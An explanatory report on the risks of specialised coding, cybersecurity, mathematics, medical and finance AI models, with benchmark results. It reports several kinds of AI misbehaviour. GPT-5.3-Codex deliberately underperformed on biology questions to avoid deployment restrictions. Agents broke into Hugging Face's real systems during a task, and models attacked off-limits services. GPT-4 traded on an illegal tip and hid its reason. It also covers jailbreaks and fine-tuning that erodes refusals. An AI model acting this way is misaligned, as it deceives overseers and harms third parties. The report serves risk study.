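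These results suggest that a coding model's risks extend beyond code. OpenAI does not intend the Codex models for conversation, but they take instructions in ordinary language, so someone can ask a coding tool about a failed experiment as easily as about a failed program. If the model can answer, its intended purpose offers little protection. OpenAI seems to agree, since it gives its coding models the same biology safeguards as the rest of the GPT-5 family.

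OpenAI is less concerned about other kinds of harmful content, because it does not think conversational tests reflect the real risks of a coding model. GPT-5.2-Codex was worse than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. OpenAI accepted this because it did not expect people to use the model for conversation. A developer can therefore accept weaker safeguards because of how it assumes customers will use a model, even though the model still has its general knowledge.

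A coding version may even refuse or limit its answers less often than the general model. On the tacit knowledge test, GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer to 30% of the questions. GPT-5.3-Codex did so on 8.3% of them, and GPT-5.2-Codex on only 0.1%. The models rarely refused on the other tests, however. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, so refusals do not make a model look less knowledgeable.

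GPT-5.3-Codex's scores may also understate its abilities, because Apollo Research found that it sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases its written reasoning mentioned avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Even so, a high troubleshooting score does not prove that a model could guide someone through making a weapon, and every model in OpenAI's comparison did worse than the experts on ProtocolQA.

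OpenAI did not try to keep biology out of its Codex models. It made GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from a reasoning model that it had also trained on mathematics, research and medicine, and it designed GPT-5.3-Codex to combine coding skill with the professional knowledge of GPT-5.2. The results for these models are good evidence about coding models that developers make by adding to a general model, but weak evidence about a coding model trained on filtered data, which might have learned almost no virology.

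### Are specialised models the better hackers?

OpenAI has released coding, cybersecurity and general models within the same families, so they can be compared. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, has examined many of them. The table gives the models' average success rates on Irregular's tests, in percent. The scores for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and the first figures for GPT-5.2-Codex come from OpenAI's reports on those models, and the last two rows come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

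| Model | Kind | Attacking networks | Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Avoiding detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Coding | 37 | 41 | 43 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Coding | 79 | 80 | 49 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | General | 100 | 80 | 53 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Coding | 86 | 72 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General | 94 | 85 | 51 |
| GPT-6 Astra | General | 100 | 100 | 52 |

Small differences in this table mean very little, because Irregular changed its selection of challenges and the software it used to run the models. When it tested GPT-5.2-Codex again two months later, the scores were 68, 75 and 52. Still, these results don't suggest that the coding versions are better at hacking than the general ones. GPT-5.2 Thinking matched or beat the newer GPT-5.3-Codex in every column, although Irregular ran the two models with different software.

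Coding models did better in OpenAI's own tests. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed all four of the Cyber Range scenarios that OpenAI gave to both it and the general model GPT-5.1, which passed only one. But Irregular found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was level with the older general model GPT-5 or slightly behind it. Irregular had not made full use of the model's ability to continue across context windows, so much of its advantage in OpenAI's tests may have come from that ability.

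Scores in the column for avoiding detection have hardly changed since GPT-5.2-Codex, while the best models now solve everything in the other two columns. This may be because ordinary programming gives a model little practice in hiding from defenders. If so, improvements in coding carry over to some parts of hacking much more than to others.

OpenAI's cybersecurity models offer a more direct comparison. GPT-6 Astra is a general model, and OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* promotes its ability to produce documents and spreadsheets. Before the model's release, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported significant advances in agentic coding and cybersecurity and said the company could no longer rule out a Critical rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating in September 2026. A Critical rating means that, with the right tools and access, the model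 can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. The first OpenAI model to reach this level was therefore a general model.

GPT-6 Cyber followed in November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find and confirm exploitable vulnerabilities while staying within limits a researcher sets. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that it is a version of Astra and that OpenAI also rates it Critical. OpenAI found that it beat Astra on most cybersecurity tasks. Irregular found the two broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber was stronger on long, multi-step tasks. Neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own challenges.

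The specialist had no clearer advantage in the previous generation. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes a test in which models look for vulnerabilities in a codebase and write reports on them. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the general GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI thinks this was because the specialist sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. If so, its lower score reflects its report writing more than its hacking ability.

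The cybersecurity models differ from general models more in which requests they refuse than in ability. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had complained that general models refused their requests. OpenAI offered GPT-5.6-Cyber to approved users for checking exploits and advanced vulnerability research. It also limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved customers, which Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, attributes to concern that the model could supercharge attacks in the wrong hands. If a criminal stole the weights of both GPT-6 models, GPT-6 Cyber would probably be more convenient because it should need less retraining to stop it refusing, but it would not be far more capable.

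GPT-6 Cyber is also better than its predecessor at staying within its instructions. OpenAI gave it difficult assignments and surrounded them with services that were easy to break into but off limits. Without safety instructions, the model attacked those services in 0.07% of runs, while GPT-5.6-Cyber did so in 5.51%. With the instructions, its rate fell to zero. This improvement mainly protects against a model that goes beyond its task, and much less against a malicious user who chooses a harmful target.

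OpenAI treated all three general models in the GPT-5.6 family as High in both cybersecurity and biology, so a rule that applied only to models sold for cybersecurity would miss much of the danger.

### How far test results carry over to real attacks

Most of these scores come from artificial tests, which can overstate what a model would achieve against a working organisation. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis of the model's published results, Astra scored 100% on the ExploitBench benchmark but only 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. It scored 42.4% on ExploitGym. The perfect score was a poor guide to how Astra would do against recent vulnerabilities. Older ones may have appeared in its training data, and the newer ones may also be harder to exploit.

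Artificial tests can also understate a model's ability. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on each of its shorter hacking tasks so that it can compare results over time, and it acknowledges that frontier models could do more without the limit. But these tasks cover only some of the skills that a real attack needs, so the results can also overstate a model's ability to carry one out.

Testers have responded with more realistic tests. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark that uses real databases, mobile devices and networks with their normal defences in place. Nobody plants a vulnerability or tells the model where to look. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

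| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did slightly better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that the labels, based on predicted difficulty, are only a rough guide to actual difficulty. Astra found several flaws that nobody had reported before, including some in a widely used database system, a common browser and an up-to-date mobile device. Irregular had switched off one of the browser's main protections, so the browser flaw would not have been enough for a full break-in under normal settings. Irregular concluded that attackers could use Astra to cause meaningful harm to real systems, though Astra had not succeeded against fully hardened ones.

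AISI has also built harder simulated networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small company with weak defences. A later network, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's record as 12 out of 12.

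AISI ran these tests with the models' cybersecurity safeguards switched off, so the results show what the models are capable of rather than what an ordinary customer could do with them. Those capabilities matter if someone steals the weights or finds a way round the safeguards. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which had advised AISI on designing its harder networks, responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience.

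In July 2026, agents running in OpenAI's test environments broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while pursuing a task that OpenAI had set them. No criminal was involved, but the agents had enough skill to break in and did so when it seemed useful for their task. Riley reports that OpenAI used this incident as the basis for its test of whether GPT-6 Cyber stays within its limits.

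### Small models and open-weight models

The case for narrow risk is much stronger for small models that only complete code. JetBrains' first Mellum, for example, doesn't run commands, read the results or change its plan, all of which an attack on a network requires. General models struggled with such attacks until recently. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in August 2025, failed all four Cyber Range scenarios for which the company reported its results, including one that required only basic moves through a network. A completion model with 4 billion parameters is very unlikely to do better.

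Such a model could still suggest insecure code or help a person write part of a malicious program. These harms are real but far from the automated attacks that OpenAI's ratings cover. The risks also stay limited only while the model is weak. Three months after GPT-5's release, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed all four scenarios that GPT-5 had failed. A company that replaces its completion model with a coding agent can't assume that the new product is as safe, even if it keeps the same name.

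Open-weight models deserve more concern than closed models with the same scores, because users can train away their refusals. AISI tested two open-weight models on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months before it and was not among the best models at hacking at the time.

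Both open-weight models are general, so these results don't show what specialising a model in code would add. AISI also treats these results as weaker evidence than those from its shorter tasks, on which the gap between open and closed models was smaller. A model that stops partway through an attack may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may be unable to follow a long plan. The distinction matters particularly for coding models, because their developers are working hard to make them better at long tasks. If only poor planning holds a model back, training on ordinary software projects could make it a more capable attacker.

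If open models stay about seven months behind, one could match Astra by the spring of 2027. That estimate is based on little evidence, and the final steps of an attack may take longer to master than the early ones. But OpenAI also expects powerful hacking abilities to spread quickly, and in its report on GPT-5.3-Codex it called support for defenders central to a good outcome.

### What defenders gain

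The skill that makes coding models dangerous also makes them valuable for security. In an early research campaign on the Firefox browser, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated as high severity. Mozilla has released fixes for many of them. Without the model, an attacker might have found some of these flaws first.

Coding models make finding vulnerabilities cheap enough for defenders to search widely. In Irregular's tests of GPT-5.2-Codex, each success at finding and exploiting a vulnerability cost an average of $5.90 in model usage fees, and a successful attack on a simulated network cost $32.80. But attackers benefit from the same prices, and they need to find only one unrepaired flaw, while defenders have to deal with all the serious ones.

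A large software company with early access to a strong model can find flaws in its own code and release fixes before criminals have a comparable model. Customers are protected only once they install the fixes, and a hospital or water company running old equipment may take months to do so or be unable to do so at all. A fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. A coding model speeds up that comparison, so defenders have less time to install the fix before the first attempts to exploit the flaw.

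## Do mathematics, medical and finance models have narrow risks?

Whether a mathematics, medical or finance model has narrow risks depends on how much harm someone could do with its specialist skill and on what else the model can do. A model that proves theorems, answers doctors' questions or summarises company accounts seems much less threatening than one that can break into a network. There is far more evidence about mathematics than about the other two fields, and it is less reassuring than most people would expect.

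### Formal provers and general models

The narrowest mathematics models are formal provers, which write proofs that a computer can check. Many write in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) explains that Lean treats every mathematical statement as a type and every proof as an object of that type. Just as a number ρ can have the type "real number", a proof that ρ < 1 has the type "ρ < 1". A part of Lean called the kernel checks a proof by mechanically confirming that it has the claimed type. Authors usually build proofs from commands called tactics, each of which changes what is left to prove, until nothing is left.

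Developers first made provers by fine-tuning language models on large collections of Lean proofs. *Compile to Compress* (2026) describes how they later added reinforcement learning, with Lean supplying the reward, so a persuasive but wrong argument gets none.

A service that returned only proofs that the Lean proof checker had accepted would be very hard to misuse, because someone who asked it about toxins would get an error message. The service would have to strip out comments, since Lean ignores them and a model could write anything there. But this protection comes from the checker, and a user who has the weights can run the model without it. DeepSeek built the largest version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on its general model DeepSeek-V3 and released the weights. The prover might answer chemistry questions badly after so much training on proofs, but that would not show that it had lost the general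 model's knowledge of chemistry.

The best-known mathematical results of 2026 came from general models. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with Claude, the company's general model. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of language models in formal mathematics, also lists Anthropic's September release of a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with excerpts from Claude's reasoning. In both cases Lean made the result trustworthy, but the model that produced it was still a general one.

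Proving the Riemann hypothesis would not break the encryption that relies on prime numbers, because an attacker could already assume the hypothesis is true and use any method that depends on it. However, a model that can prove it may also be able to find weaknesses in cryptography.

### What mathematics training does to other abilities

If mathematics training also improved a model's reasoning about chemistry or biology, a mathematics specialist could be more dangerous outside its field than its base model. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested this by training Qwen3-14B-Base, a general model, on mathematics problems alone. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers, and fine-tuned another on worked solutions written by a larger model. The scores below are percentages.

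| Test | Base model | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning on solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Healthcare questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
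| Recognising false statements (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems alone improved the model on every test in the table. The fine-tuned copy became much worse at following instructions but gained 13 points in science. It scored only 2.3 on HaluEval, probably because it had stopped giving answers in the expected form. Some of the gains may also come from changes in answer format, because the base model had not yet learned to answer questions in the way these tests require.

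The style of the training examples matters too. In *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models on short solutions mixed with ordinary conversations. Each did worse on six of eight general reasoning tests than a model trained on conversations alone. Continued pretraining on mathematical text had mixed results. DeepSeekMath beat its base model on six of the eight tests, but Rho-Math did so on only four.

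Training on long solutions in which the writer checks each step had a very different effect. Zhou and colleagues examined LIMO, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that other researchers had fine-tuned on just 817 mathematics examples of this kind. It scored 10.2% higher than the original model on graduate-level science questions and 11.8% higher on a logic test. It also wrote longer answers in other fields. Since 817 mathematics problems can't teach a model much science, the training probably brought out ability the model already had by getting it to reason for longer. Someone testing the limits of a general model's ability in chemistry might therefore train it on mathematics first.

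The benefit does not extend to every field. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), models trained on mathematics or science scored only about 30% on a logic test, while models trained on logic scored about 97%. The order of training also mattered. Training on mathematics before science raised the science score by 2.5 points compared with science training alone, but training on mathematics afterwards lowered it by 12.9 points.

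A more recent experiment found no such loss. *ROSS* (2026) describes a method that trains a model on its own earlier attempts at problems. After more mathematics training with this method, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model also improved on two programming tests and one test of following instructions. None of these experiments tested help with weapons or other dangerous tasks, but they suggest that mathematics training is an unreliable way to make a general model narrow, and that it sometimes makes the model more capable in other fields.

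### AI and cryptography

Mathematical skill can do the most direct harm in cryptography. Secure websites, messages and payments rely on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Anyone who finds a shortcut could read private messages or forge the digital signatures that prove who sent something, even if the software had no bugs.

Claude Mythos Preview had already found mistakes in code that implements cryptographic algorithms. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported flaws in the algorithms themselves. One was in HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that the attack used a previously unknown symmetry to recover a secret key in about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server (only about 355 core-hours). But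 the attack worked on HAWK-256, a version that serves as a challenge for researchers, and it affected no system in use.

The other result concerned AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. The 128-bit version scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers often attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much margin remains. Claude made an existing attack on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster. Since

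log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 and log₂ 800 ≈ 9.6

the saving is equivalent to shortening a key by about 8 to 10 bits. The attacker would still need an impractical number of chosen messages encrypted with the victim's key, and the full ten rounds remain secure.

AI has also found mistakes in how researchers combine sound mathematical ideas. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) had agents form and test hypotheses about published cryptographic designs, then reviewed the evidence they produced. Eight designs failed to meet their stated claims. One was a commitment scheme, which should bind the sender to one message but could be opened to any message. Another was an electronic voting protocol that failed to stop voters from proving how they had voted. The attacks exploited how the designs used hard mathematical problems and did not solve the problems themselves. The study found no attack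 on three other targets.

In late November an internal research version of Claude found a way for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the cryptographic standards that the US government chose to withstand quantum computers. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations to break even the weakest versions, which is beyond any conceivable machine. A panel of outside cryptographers found that the work gave ordinary computers no new way to break the standards. Three other papers released with it supported the security of this type of cryptography.

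The most serious discoveries are still secret, so outsiders can't yet judge how much AI has weakened the cryptography now in use. On 2 December US security agencies announced that AI companies had told them of findings that affect some of it. Three days later, in a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found flaws in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies do not consider the flaws an immediate threat to the public, and the new post-quantum standards are not affected.

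Official advice gives few clues about which algorithms are weak. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the National Security Agency told operators of sensitive government systems to remove several widely used encryption methods, without saying that anyone had broken them. It also suggested using larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap.

The industry's response shows how seriously it takes the problem. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. An executive order in June had given US agencies until 2035. After a confidential briefing, Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said that "post-AI" might be a better name for the new standards (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

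Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities that use a common type of elliptic-curve key from 15 March 2027. These authorities verify the identity of websites, so anyone who could forge their signatures could impersonate a bank or an email provider. Google cites increased urgency but does not mention the AI discoveries.

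New standards can protect future messages but not those an adversary has already recorded. The NSA believes adversaries are collecting encrypted information now in the hope of reading it later. Finding a weakness early still helps defenders if they can replace the affected systems before someone else finds it.

Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They are treating a mathematical skill as dangerous in itself. A specialised model that was equally good at mathematics would need similar safeguards, even if it knew nothing about biology or hacking. No specialised model is known to have found any of these cryptographic weaknesses, and a small prover that can only complete Lean proofs is unlikely to find one. But training a model for research-level mathematics improves the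 skill used to find them.

### Where medicine meets hazardous biology

Most of the harm a medical model could do would fall on patients. It might recommend the wrong dose or miss a serious illness, and a hospital that relied on it could repeat the same mistake thousands of times. Someone could also use it to poison a person or obtain drugs by deception. These harms can be fatal, but they are smaller in scale than a deliberate epidemic.

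Clinical knowledge partly overlaps with hazardous biology. Doctors and people planning to misuse a pathogen both need to know how an infection spreads, what makes it severe and which drugs it resists. But doctors rarely need to know how to produce or modify a pathogen. That takes laboratory skill, which is why OpenAI's biology tests for its coding models concentrate on troubleshooting experiments. A high score on a medical licensing exam is weak evidence of this skill.

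The overlap also depends on which medical data a developer uses. Biomedical research papers contain far more laboratory methods than records of consultations do. Papers in the PubMed database provided much of the biology material for the unlearning experiments in WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge bordering on dangerous subjects. Developers use the same database to train medical models. A model trained from scratch on hospital notes could therefore have much narrower risks than one trained on the research literature, even if customers used both for the same work.

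Rathi and Radford's filtering experiments suggest that models can learn medicine and biology separately, since removing medical text from the training data did little harm to the model's knowledge of biology. However, the experiments did not test whether a model could learn medicine well without the hazardous parts of biology.

This separation matters less for the medical models that developers release, because most start from a general model. KMed-31B and MedGemma, for example, both started with whatever Google's Gemma models had learned about pathogens. There is little reason to expect that training them to interpret scans or talk to patients would remove that knowledge.

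### What medical safety tests measure

Han, Kumar and colleagues (2024) created *MedSafetyBench* to test whether language models follow medical ethics. It contains 1,800 harmful medical requests, each with an example of a safe answer, based on the American Medical Association's principles of ethics. *CARES* (2025) extends the approach to more than 18,000 prompts, some of which disguise a harmful request or put it in a role-play. It also includes harmless questions, so it can detect models that refuse too often. Many leading models agreed to disguised harmful requests and refused safe ones with unusual wording.

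These benchmarks are useful to hospitals, but they measure which requests a model complies with, not whether it has dangerous knowledge. Complying with every unethical request doesn't show that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and refusals can hide detailed knowledge of virology that a short round of fine-tuning would expose. Testing for that knowledge would mean giving a medical model and its base model the same laboratory questions and trying hard to elicit correct answers from both. No developer seems to have published such a comparison.

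### Protein design by general models

Until recently, protein design relied mainly on specialised biology models. Many drugs work by binding to a particular protein in the body, so designing a new protein that binds to a chosen target is an important step in drug development. The same skill could help someone design a harmful protein.

OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) that its general models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to all five targets. The overall success rate was about 11%, according to UA.News in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). Specialised models still helped to supply sequences and choose candidates, so the result does not show that general models can replace them. Binding is only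 one of the properties that a drug or a toxin needs.

The result still weakens the case for controlling biological risk by restricting only specialised models. Evo 2's developers, for example, left certain viruses out of its training data, but that does not limit a general model that can design proteins and operate other biology software. A medical assistant built on such a model might have these abilities too, even if its developer had never considered protein design.

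Companies have begun to base access to models on who the user is. Google DeepMind gives the weights of AlphaFold 3 only to academic researchers who apply and accept limits on their use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one model. Fable is available to the public with strong biology safeguards, while organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos. These rules can reduce misuse, but they suggest that the developers do not regard the models as narrow.

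### Finance: fraud, manipulation and instability

A finance model can harm customers by recommending unsuitable investments or unfairly denying them credit. Criminals could use one to write convincing investment scams or forge company documents. Traders could use one to manipulate markets, for instance by spreading false rumours or by making demand look stronger than it is with orders they intend to cancel. All of these can ruin people financially, but none gives the user a direct means of mass killing.

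General models can do most of this as well. Fraud depends more on persuasion, fluent writing and plausible details than on expert financial analysis, so a criminal would gain little from a specialist model. A bank also has good reason to build its assistant on a general model, since GPT-4 outperformed BloombergGPT in Li and colleagues' comparison. Even BloombergGPT's training data went beyond finance and included biomedical papers.

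Some finance models have narrow risks. A small model that labels headlines "positive" or "negative" can't explain how to launder money, because it can only output those labels. Its owner can still misuse the labels in a trading scheme, but the model contributes very little to any harm outside finance.

In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) put GPT-4 in charge of a simulated stock portfolio. The model received a merger tip that it could not legally use. It often traded on the tip, then hid the real reason from its simulated manager. GPT-4 is an old general model and the setting was artificial, but the result shows that a model can break financial rules without a malicious user.

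*Uncovering the Vulnerability of Large Language Models in the Financial Domain via Risk Concealment* (2025) tested malicious requests that hid their illegal purpose at first and revealed it gradually over several messages. Across nine widely used models, about 93% of these attacks obtained an answer that would break financial regulations. The tests covered only compliance with financial rules, so they provide no evidence about help with weapons or hacking.

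Financial regulators worry about risks that arise when many firms rely on the same or similar AI, which testing one model in isolation would miss. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from major economies, warned in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that many firms could come to depend on the same few AI suppliers. Similar models could also lead firms to make similar trades, which would make a market fall further and faster. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Bank of England raised the related concern that a flaw in a widely used model could cause many firms to misjudge the same risk.

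A simple example shows why sharing a model matters. Suppose each of ten banks has a 5% chance of badly misjudging a certain type of loan. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten make the mistake together is

0.05¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹³

or about one in ten trillion. If they all use one model and follow its judgement, the chance is 5%. Real banks fall somewhere between these extremes, because they also use their own data and staff.

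Specialisation does not solve this problem and could make it worse. If one finance model became much better than its competitors, more firms would adopt it and share its mistakes. The danger depends largely on how many firms use the model and how much authority they give it, so a model with modest abilities could contribute to a crisis. Regulators have ways to contain the damage, such as lending to banks in difficulty or suspending trading. These measures have no equivalent once a dangerous pathogen is spreading.

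### Which field has the strongest case?

The case for contained risk is strongest for finance models. Their specialised skills have no obvious connection to weapons, and governments would have some opportunity to intervene even in a severe financial crisis. But this argument is mainly about finance as a field, rather than everything the models can do. There seem to be no public tests of whether finance models can help with biology or hacking, and finance models built on capable general models may well be able to.

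Medical models have the second-strongest case for narrow risks. Much clinical work has little to do with making pathogens, and a model trained from scratch on carefully chosen patient records could have fairly narrow risks. The case is weaker for models trained on the biomedical literature, and weaker still for those built on general models that can already troubleshoot virology experiments. The lack of dangerous-capability tests matters more for medical models than for finance models because there is a specific reason to expect them to have dangerous knowledge.

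Of the three domains, the case for narrow risks is weakest for mathematics, although a small prover behind a strict checker may be safer than any medical or finance assistant. Frontier AI has already found weaknesses in cryptography that people use every day. A strong mathematics model could still need tight security even if its developer removed everything else it knows.

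## Does specialisation change how a model behaves?

The risks of a specialised model depend on its behaviour as well as its abilities. Fine-tuning can make a model more likely to help with harmful requests without teaching it anything harmful. Suppose a general model can write a convincing scam email but refuses to. If it writes the email after an insurer has fine-tuned it on claims forms, it has become more dangerous even though the training taught it nothing about scams.

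Researchers have found that many specialised models refuse fewer harmful requests than their base models do. More rarely, a model trained on flawed examples starts to give harmful answers that nobody asked for.

### How harmless data can weaken refusals

Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests near the end of its training. In 2023 Qi and colleagues showed that later fine-tuning could partly undo this, even when nobody intended it. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two innocuous, general collections of instructions and answers. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that both models then gave more harmful responses on average. Other researchers saw the same effect after training a model on school mathematics.

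One explanation is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model trained on a new task can lose its tendency to refuse harmful requests, just as it can lose knowledge. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 2 7B safety training with 10,000 examples, then fine-tuned it on one of three harmless tasks. The model complied with 66% of harmful requests after training on mathematics and 46% after training on code, but only 6% after learning to label film reviews as positive or negative. A commercial model with more safety training might lose less of it.

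Another explanation is that almost every example in domain data is a request followed by a helpful answer, so the model is trained to comply but not to refuse. This can't fully explain the effect, however. Fraser and colleagues had a small Llama model answer the Alpaca and Dolly questions, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. These data also consisted of questions and helpful answers, but they did far less damage than the original datasets. Training changes a model's weights very little when the model already predicts the examples well, so the result fits the forgetting explanation better.

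A third possibility is that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer. Each token depends on those before it, so an answer that opens with "I cannot" will usually continue as a refusal. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B began all its refusals on a web-browsing test with those words. After they fine-tuned it to operate websites, it was much more likely to open with an action.

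They then forced the fine-tuned model to begin each answer with "I can't". The model, which had refused none of the harmful web tasks in this test, now refused all of them. It had therefore kept its ability to refuse, much as other fine-tuned models keep knowledge they seem to have lost. But the forced opening also made it refuse harmless web tasks, and its success rate on them fell from 22.4% to 10.3%.

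### Skill and willingness in AI agents

Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned three open-weight models on harmless demonstrations of web browsing. They also fine-tuned these models and two closed ones, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on harmless coding tasks. All five models then completed harmful tasks more often than before.

An agent completes a harmful task only if it is both willing and competent:

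share completed = (1 − share refused) × success rate on tasks not refused

The table applies this to some of their results. All figures are percentages. The last column is calculated from the other two and is a rough measure of skill, because an agent can fail a task for many reasons.

| Model and field | Harmful tasks refused, before → after | Harmful tasks completed | Completed when not refused |
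|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 9B, code | 14 → 1 | 63 → 72 | 73 → 73 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 20 → 3 | 50 → 78 | 63 → 80 |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 40 → 37 | 30 → 42 | 50 → 67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 32 → 8 | 24 → 62 | 35 → 67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, web | 3 → 13 | 14 → 57 | 15 → 65 |

After fine-tuning, GLM-4 became more dangerous at coding only because it refused less. Qwen2.5 refused more harmful web tasks but completed four times as many, because it had become much better at using websites. Llama 3.1 completed more tasks both because it refused less and because it had become more skilled. If it had kept refusing 32% of the tasks, its greater skill alone would have raised the share it completed from 24% to about 46%. The drop in refusals accounts for the rest of the increase.

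A developer who measured only refusals would conclude that Qwen2.5 had become safer. The distinction between refusals and skill also affects what the developer can do about the risk. More safety training may bring refusals back, but removing the added skill would defeat the purpose of the fine-tuning.

### How much safety do medical, legal and finance models lose?

The size of the loss varies widely, and some specialised models are safer than their general counterparts. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, put 72 language models in charge of a simulated robot in a hospital room. They gave each model 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving a patient someone else's medicine, and counted how often its responses broke the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

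The study tested fourteen medical models alongside the general models they were based on. Seven of the fourteen had a lower violation rate than their general counterparts. On average the medical models did 3.4 points better, a difference that could easily be chance. The UltraMedical models did better than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models did worse. MedGemma did worse at 4 billion parameters and better at 27 billion.

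The choice of general model seems to matter more than specialisation. The median violation rate was 72.8% for open-weight models and 23.7% for closed ones, and among open-weight models, newer and larger ones tended to be safer. A hospital that fine-tunes a weak general model on medical data therefore can't expect that training to make it safe.

Paramkusham found that fine-tuning small models on health, law and finance modestly reduced their refusals of harmful requests. One of the three models, TinyLlama, refused none of the 200 harmful test requests even before fine-tuning, so its refusal rate could not fall. In the other two, the share of harmful requests not refused rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points. The largest increase was in Gemma-2 2B after health training, from 1.5% to 11.8%. Legal training made almost no difference to either model.

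After legal training, Llama 3.2 1B answered 10% of harmful requests, not the 70% reported in the first version of that study. The scoring program had searched for refusals such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, so it missed refusals where the model used a curly one, as it often did.

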